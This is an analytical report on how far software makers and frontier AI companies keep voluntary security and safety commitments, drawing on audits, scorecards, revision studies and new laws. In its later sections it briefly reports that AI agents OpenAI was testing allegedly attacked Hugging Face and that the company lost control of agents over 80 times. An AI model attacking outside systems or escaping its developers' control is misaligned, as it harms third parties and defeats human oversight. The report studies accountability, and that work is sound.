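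Twenty percent of manufacturers had already decided against contributing security fixes, and another 39% did not know whether they would. The 51% that wait for others to fix flaws have chosen the option that costs least today. Firms seem to respond to their own immediate costs, and arguments about long-run savings have not yet changed what most of them do.

### Visibility and promises without sanctions

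The evidence is mixed on whether firms follow a guideline more readily when outsiders can check. The nine companies that Williams and Migues studied scored far higher on vulnerability disclosure, which outsiders can see, than on using the SBOMs of components, which they cannot. But very few websites have a security.txt file, which anyone can check for. Visibility probably matters only when someone checks and can act on the result, as a retailer can when it chooses which devices to sell.

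In economic theory, one problem with joint promises that nobody checks is free riding, where a firm leaves the effort to others while sharing the benefit. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces this temptation to the fact that one firm's failure often hurts the whole industry.

One problem is adverse selection, where a programme attracts the firms with the most to hide. Suppose that joining costs $300,000 and reduces a firm's losses from bad publicity by a fifth. A clean firm that expects to lose $1 million would save $200,000, so it stays out. A dirty firm that expects to lose $10 million would save $2 million, so it joins. The other problem is moral hazard. Once the dirty firm is a member, it can skip the expensive work of cleaning up because nobody will find out.

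King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested these ideas on Responsible Care, a programme the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

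All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Members set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

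It was also reasonable to expect the programme to work, because members could embarrass laggards at meetings of chief executives, the codes could change what managers considered normal, and firms could teach one another cheaper ways to reduce pollution. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger.

King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other US chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the programme began. They measured each plant's toxic emissions relative to the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After the programme started, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

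Firms chose whether to join, so members' slower progress might reflect some other difference between the groups. But members started out dirtier, and dirtier firms usually have more easy reductions available, which should have made members faster. Non-members may also have copied some of the codes, which would hide part of the programme's benefit. The study is good evidence that joining did not speed up progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed progress.

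The industry did improve as a whole. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

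CISA's Secure by Design pledge relies on firms to report their own progress, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did in its early years, so there is a clear risk that firms will sign and then do little (moral hazard). It is less certain that poor performers are more likely to sign (adverse selection), because many signatories sell security products and want to be known as leaders. A poor performer could still sign to blend in with them.

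Nobody appears to have compared signatories with similar firms that did not sign. King and Lenox could make that comparison because US law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. Software has no equally good measure, because counts of publicly recorded flaws also rise when firms search harder.

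## Audits of AI companies' voluntary promises

AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models, protect them from theft and set limits on risk. Researchers have checked these promises more closely than the ones software makers made in CISA's Secure by Design pledge. Starting in July 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable models.

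### Scoring the White House promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model.

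Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. They gathered the main documents by hand and used an AI search service to look for others. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed on a score for each.

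Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each answered "yes" at random 53% of the time would agree on about half of the scores. The scorers' 75.6% agreement was about halfway between that level and full agreement ((0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51). The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI satisfied one more than Anthropic.

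| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
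| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The promises with more indicators have more influence on the overall average. If all eight counted equally, it would be about 48%.

The paper also contains a figure of 22.9% for model weight security, because its charts and text differ on one company, Palantir. The charts give Palantir full marks (three points), for a total of 11 points out of 48. In the text, Palantir is among the 11 companies that scored zero and no company got full marks, which makes the total 8 out of 48, or 17%.

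### Why some companies scored higher

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety, averaged 74.4%. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten companies averaged about 40%.

The researchers also found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. But the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 36.7%, so the date of signing adds little to what Forum membership already explains.

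Membership itself earned companies some points, because the researchers largely used it to decide which companies belonged to a forum that shares information on risks. That indicator is worth 3.3 points, far less than the gap of about 34. Members are also large companies with products central to the commitments, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

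### What a zero and a one mean

A zero in this audit means the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes. The company may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero for weight security.

Companies can reasonably defend some of those zeros on grounds of secrecy, since a detailed account of their security could help a thief. But secrecy does not justify all of them, because at least one company satisfied each of the three weight security indicators, and Anthropic disclosed that it has an insider risk programme without describing how to evade it. Other zeros went to companies that mostly do not develop models and may have few weights to protect.

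Some points were too easy to earn. The clearest case is the 92% average for marking AI-generated content, since eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%. Removing the 32 automatic points from both the score and the maximum lowers the overall average only from 53% to 50%, but individual companies can lose much more. For example, a company with no audio or image models and 11 points out of 30 (37%) would drop to 7 out of 26 (27%) without its four automatic points.

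All 16 companies also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they all belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do even without a promise. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The researchers gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. But the researchers did not accept companies' own claims. Meta claimed that publishing information about its models fulfilled its promise to share information on risks, but the researchers gave points only when a company shared information it had not made public.

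### Did the promises change anything?

The audit cannot show that a promise changed what any company did. The researchers scored each company once and had no scores from before July 2023, or from companies that had not signed, to compare with. A company that already tested its models in 2022 and one that started because of its promise would both get a score of one.

The scope of the promises also makes it harder to judge whether companies kept them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and a company whose flagship was weaker than GPT-4 could argue that the July text did not apply to it.

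An earlier check relied on companies' own reports. A year after the first companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on testing models and marking AI content than on sharing information or rewarding people who report flaws, according to Wang and colleagues, whose own scores largely match these findings.

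A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and to AI companies that never signed, such as Mistral. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they would have done without it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

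The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a document. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, signatories agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025.

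Sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its page shows that others had joined by February 2025, and the total is now 20.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave no company a grade above B−, and six got an F.

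The number of companies with a published framework had risen to 12 by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and first proposed this kind of policy. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined later.

Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* places IBM and Samsung between these six and the signatories with full frameworks. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

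The promise probably led some companies to publish safety policies. METR analysed three policies in the first edition of its report in August 2024 and 12 in December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published none. But two companies are a very small comparison group, and legislators in the EU and California were preparing to require such policies at the same time.

### How complete the frameworks are

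A company can publish a framework that leaves out what it promised to include. METR checked 12 frameworks for nine common elements, three of which are similar to the core Seoul commitments.

| What the signatory had done by December 2025 | Signatories | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| Included conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
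| Included conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Included all three of these elements | 6 | 30% |

The last row comes from comparing METR's lists of companies. The six companies are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their frameworks also contain all of METR's other elements. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The Seoul text specifies thresholds of risk, so capability thresholds match it only approximately.

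METR recorded only whether an element was present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded how much detail the same 12 companies gave. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. One researcher scored three of the four areas the criteria covered, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the scores.

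Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores measure companies against a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They are not shares of promises kept, because the Seoul commitments do not require companies to match the nuclear industry. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

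Much of the shortfall comes from wording. The researchers scored phrases such as "may consider" pausing development lower than firm promises, because they do not commit a company to a pause. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's was too high.

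Neither METR's count nor these scores show whether companies do what their frameworks describe. Stelling and colleagues give one example of a company that did not: xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of xAI's framework had also included specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds.

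### Two current scorecards

The newest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, covers what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, against 100 indicators. They ask each company for a report and gather the information themselves if the company does not send one.

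Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall in the average score exaggerates how much less companies disclosed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and scored low: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without them the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the drop. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also changed the indicators for the first time, adding new ones and requiring more useful disclosures (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

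Companies also cooperated less, which is a clearer sign of decline. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. All nine companies in both editions prepared their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Participation is voluntary and requires little more than staff time, so the share that agrees directly measures how willing companies are to answer outsiders.

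The other scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*, covers safety more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

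This index relies more on judgement than the White House audit does. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot reproduce a result. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, but companies with more to report are also more likely to answer.

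The table compares three of the scorecards for the companies that appear in most of them.

| Company | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F |

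The companies rank in nearly the same order across scorecards, but their scores vary. Anthropic, for example, scored 80% when researchers gave a point for any adequate public evidence and 34% when researchers compared its framework with aviation and nuclear practice. Forecasters can therefore trust the ranking more than any single percentage.

Companies rank differently depending on what an audit measures. IBM scored 53% in the White House audit but came first in the transparency index with a score of 95. OpenAI came first in the White House audit, but in the transparency index it got no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and structure.

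Public evidence may also become less informative. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that companies increasingly share information privately, which recent laws and commitments encourage. If so, companies could score lower with outside auditors while telling governments more.

### When companies' own rules were tested in 2026

A safety rule is tested only when following it would disadvantage the company. No one records every such occasion, and a company that quietly ignores a rule may go unnoticed. The cases below therefore show what can happen, but they cannot show how often companies follow their rules.

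Several companies had promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the report that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

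METR had found conditions for halting development in the policies of all four companies, half of the eight it counted. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates the share of signatories that firmly promise to halt. It is unclear how far the count has fallen, because the institute did not date each change and a weakened condition might still meet METR's definition.

The companies have a serious argument against stopping alone. If other developers continue, the world may be no safer and the most careful company will have less influence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause if other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time and in a way that everyone can verify. But the companies did not define what would trigger or end a pause, and none agreed to go first.

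Promises that depend on what competitors do can also weaken everyone's standards. For example, company A could drop a safeguard because company B released a similar model without it, and B could then cite A's decision when it drops another. Both models would be less safe even though each company followed its own rules. Stelling and colleagues warned about this in 2025.

Rules that change often are hard to audit because an auditor has to choose between the rule in force on the day of a decision and the rule the company originally promised to follow. If the auditor uses the rule in force, a company can avoid a violation by rewriting the rule before it applies. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, between September 2023 and May 2025. Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026, reached version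 3.3 by May, and has since published version 3.4.

Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of its model, keeping its bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, it lost the contract as a result. Losing a contract is much better evidence of commitment than a published policy, since a company that did not take its limits seriously would have signed.

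The same limits look weaker in a later case. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used it. He still maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If a company cannot see how a customer uses its model, it cannot be sure that the customer stays within its limits.

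## How far the software record carries over to frontier AI

AI companies made their first joint safety promises to the White House in July 2023, so their record is short. The software record is longer and covers far more firms. To use it, a forecaster has to reason from a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to forecast a new one.

The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, finds how often the outcome occurred in it, and adjusts that rate for the ways the new case differs. Starting from a rate keeps the forecaster from judging a company only by its plans, which nearly every signatory can describe. Choosing the class is the hardest part. Most cases in a broad class are unlike the new one, but narrowing the class to closer matches often leaves so few that chance can decide the rate.

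### Which software figures belong in the class

| Class | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All firms or projects | Popular GitHub projects that publish their own SBOM | 0.56% |
| All firms or projects | Device makers with a disclosure policy in 2018 | 9.7% |
| Security-focused firms | BSIMM firms that create SBOMs for deployed software | 21% |
| Security-focused firms | BSIMM firms that make code review mandatory | 62% |
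| Signatories of a public pledge | First 68 Secure by Design signatories on CISA's progress page after a year | up to 15% |

The rates for all firms are a poor match for frontier AI companies that sign commitments. Those companies know what they have signed, while most of the firms and volunteers counted in the rates had promised nothing, and many had probably never heard of the guideline.

The BSIMM firms resemble frontier developers more closely because they have money and a security team. They made no public promise either, but their rates are useful for judging how much adoption varies between practices.

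Pledge signatories are the best match for frontier AI developers, since they are named companies that made a public promise with a date attached. The 15% counts only the progress reports on CISA's incomplete page. It is a fair estimate of how often an outsider could find evidence there, but it probably understates the share of firms that took some action.

### Reasons to expect a similar record

Software firms and AI companies both did least where a promise required new and expensive work. The nine companies that Williams and Migues assessed scored 0.97 for automated scanning but 0.03 for using the software bills of materials (SBOMs) of their components. In the White House audit, AI companies scored 64% for public reporting and 17% for protecting model weights, although secrecy may explain part of that gap.

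Within weeks of the White House announcement in 2023, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments were vaguely worded. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, but did not say how the results would affect release decisions. They also promised to release model weights "only when intended", without explaining how they would decide. CISA's pledge gave software makers similar freedom.

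Outside checks are weak in both industries. CISA did not verify whether companies kept its pledge, and as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out, the White House created no mechanism to monitor its AI commitments. AI companies attract more independent auditors than software firms do, but most of these auditors work from public documents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California later sued OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are right, an auditor who read only published documents would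 have missed most of the incidents.

Competitive pressure is probably stronger in AI than in software. A firm that publishes an SBOM loses few sales, while a developer that pauses a model may lose its lead. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. AI developers could therefore keep promises to stop less often than the software record suggests. Anthropic's refusal of the US Defense Department's terms is a counterexample.

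### Reasons to expect a different record

Only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, compared with several hundred for CISA's pledge, so a small non-profit can read every Seoul signatory's documents. Twelve of the 20 had published a safety framework by December 2025, while only 15 of 267 CISA signatories are known to have described their progress. The rates differ partly because Seoul required companies to publish a document, while CISA let them say nothing. With only 20 companies, each one also changes the Seoul rate by five percentage points.

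Heavy scrutiny should also improve compliance, but mainly where outsiders can see it. The Seoul signatories did better at publishing frameworks than at including the promised contents, and only six of the 20 included all three core elements that METR checked.

Staff who care about safety might press their employers to keep promises, and the California complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about loss of control. No software study in this reference measured the effect of such pressure, so there is no rate to adjust for frontier AI. The pressure also depends on whether employees can speak safely. California's frontier AI law requires developers to give staff who handle serious incidents a yearly notice of their rights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that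 late amendments narrowed whom the law protects.

Larger stakes give only limited reason to expect AI companies to follow voluntary guidelines more often than software firms do. A disaster at an AI company could hurt far more people than a flaw in accounting software, but most of them would be outsiders, and a firm responds mainly to its own losses. Even after the Bhopal disaster, members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

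### Promises that companies write and rewrite

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and a company would presumably keep a promise that it chose and worded itself. The Leiden survey gives this some support. Custom frameworks were common in the survey, and 22 of 29 respondents estimated that their projects enforced about three quarters or more of their framework.

A company can change the promises it writes. Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 AI developers' frameworks for *Silent Revision* and compared each commitment in one version with its counterpart in the next. The comparison covered 12 pairs of versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the pace of progress as a numerical example in a threshold for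 AI that speeds up research, and later removed it.

The 75% is a share of changes and leaves out the many commitments that did not change. The older versions in Zhu's pairs contained 536 commitments, and about 43% of them became weaker, disappeared or moved at the next revision. The developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. If additions count as changes, a little under half of all changes were weakenings. The frameworks were not clearly shrinking overall, but a reader relying on a particular promise had a substantial chance of losing it.

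Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's account of the revision. For 64% of the changes, readers could learn nothing, or only that something in that general area had changed. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Anthropic published marked-up texts showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

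Zhu's finding on the direction in which commitments changed is firmer than the finding on whether companies announced the changes. No other person coded the changes independently. Zhu used Claude models for the first pass and the checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. Two other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu on whether and how a commitment had changed, but agreed less on whether the company had announced the change.

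A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether a promise will survive revision and whether the company will keep it. Suppose 57% of commitments come through a revision without becoming weaker, and the company keeps 80% of those (the 80% is only illustrative). The company then keeps about 46% of its promises as first made (0.57 × 0.80), but an auditor who read only the latest version would report 80%.

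### A forecast from pledge signatories

If a frontier AI company signs a new voluntary commitment, what is the chance that an outsider will find public evidence a year later that the company has carried out a given part of it?

**Step 1: the starting rate.** The rate for signatories of CISA's pledge is 15%.

**Step 2: the AI evidence.** The average company in the White House audit met 53% of the indicators.

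**Step 3: the combination.** Write *s* for the software rate, *a* for the AI rate and *w* for the weight on software, between 0 and 1. The forecast is

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*a*.

With equal weights, it is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 53% = 34%.

No data determine *w*. The audit covers the frontier AI industry itself, which favours a low weight on software. But one rate is a share of firms and the other is an average share of indicators, and the audit gave companies some points that they did nothing to earn. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

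| Choice | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 15% software, 53% AI, equal weights | 34% |
| Software rate from GitHub projects with an SBOM (0.56%) | 27% |
| Software rate from BSIMM firms that create SBOMs (21%) | 37% |
| Software rate from BSIMM firms with mandatory code review (62%) | 58% |
| AI rate from weight security only (17%) | 16% |
| AI rate from Frontier Model Forum members only (74.4%) | 45% |
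| Weight of 80% on software | 22% |
| Weight of 20% on software | 45% |

The software rate can change the forecast by 31 points, the AI rate by 29 and the weight by 23. Switching from all GitHub projects to BSIMM firms that create SBOMs adds only 10 points, while switching from SBOMs to code review within the same BSIMM firms adds 21, so the practice promised matters at least as much as who promised it.

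It therefore makes sense to compare similar practices in software and AI. For a promise to continue a familiar practice, averaging the rates for code review (62%) and public reporting by AI companies (64%) gives a forecast of 63%. For a promise of new and costly work, averaging the rates for SBOMs (21%) and weight security (17%) gives 19%. These forecasts are more useful than the overall 34%, although the second partly reflects what companies keep secret.

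The Seoul commitments offer a rough check on the 34% forecast. By The Midas Project's count, at most six of the 16 original signatories (38%) had publicly fulfilled every part soon after the deadline. The forecast is close to that figure, while the 15% software rate alone would have been far too low and the 53% AI rate alone too high. This is a single case, though, and a forecaster in 2024 could not have known the CISA count, which dates from June 2025, four months after the Seoul deadline.

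The forecast covers only public evidence. A company can publish everything it promised and then break its own rule when a rival releases a better model, and neither software reports nor AI audits show how often this happens.

### Promises that work only if every firm keeps them

Some promises protect the public only if no firm breaks them. If six companies could each build a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, and five refuse to publish their models' weights, the sixth can still make such a model available to anyone by publishing its own.

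Take the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and suppose that each keeps such a promise with probability 0.744. That number is the average share of indicators the members met in the White House audit. It is not a measured probability of keeping a promise, and it serves here only as an illustration. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all six keep the promise is

0.744⁶ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

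If they always act alike, so that one company's choice settles what the others do, the chance is 74%. A simple model covers the cases in between. Let *c* be the chance that the six act as one, and suppose they otherwise decide independently. The chance that all six keep the promise is

0.744*c* + 0.17(1 − *c*),

which is about 46% when *c* is one half.

The chance that every company keeps the promise depends heavily on how many companies there are and how reliable each one is. Adding a seventh company that keeps the promise half of the time would cut that chance from 17% to about 8%. For six independent companies to have a 90% chance of all keeping the promise, each would need about a 98% chance of keeping it.

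Correlation improves the odds that all six companies keep a promise only if each company's own probability stays at 74%, and competition could lower it. Suppose each company would keep its promise 74% of the time if left alone, but all of them drop it as soon as one does. The companies then always act alike, but each one's rate falls to 17%, which is also how often all six keep the promise. Promises that depend on what competitors do carry this risk. A joint pause that outsiders can verify might avoid it, because each company would know whether its rivals had stopped.

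Correlation between companies also makes it more likely that they all break the promise. If each of six companies has a 26% chance of breaking it, the chance that all six do is about 0.03% if they act independently and 26% if they always act alike.

### California's law and its first year

Several voluntary promises are now legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois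 have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 also makes a company's own framework enforceable. A large developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, according to another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). That firm adds that a developer already meets some of the disclosure duties if its existing model documents contain the required information, so it may comply with those duties without changing its behaviour.

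A penalty may not persuade a company to disclose something if disclosure would cost it more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a separate California law on training data, which has penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, if disclosure would expose it to copyright or privacy claims. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, 400 times higher, but that is still small for the largest developers.

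Companies might also promise less once their frameworks are enforceable. Zhu's data show no sign of this so far. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in the three version pairs completed before the law took effect, and 72% in the five completed afterwards. Companies did not become more open about changes either. The share that readers could not identify from the company's account rose from 60% to 67%. Eight pairs are too few to measure the law's effect.

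The law also includes a duty to report critical safety incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The opening page of the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so a court may still examine whether a frontier developer did what it said it would do.

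*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It lists choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Until the state settles these, two researchers could calculate different compliance rates for the same companies.

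### The EU code and US access before release

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce its AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers must comply with the Act, but they can do so by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or show that they comply in another way. According to Zhu, signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks, review them at least every 12 months and send each update with a list of changes.

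Late in 2025, Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies in their transparency index had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta and DeepSeek, had signed none of it. The 54% rate measures willingness to use this route, not compliance, because the legal duties also apply to companies that refuse to sign. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a different code, which covers transparency rules such as labelling AI-generated images.

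The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed since. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, so there is still no compliance rate.

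The same newsletter summarises an open letter in which civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The US government's software attestations had the same weakness of relying on companies' own declarations.

Parts of the code also need interpretation before anyone can score compliance with them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of one commitment, which covers who within a company manages the most serious risks. It recommends a detailed checklist for a clause that requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility.

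In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials were withholding details of the framework in early November. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many companies take part, and participation under such pressure would not show how often companies comply voluntarily.

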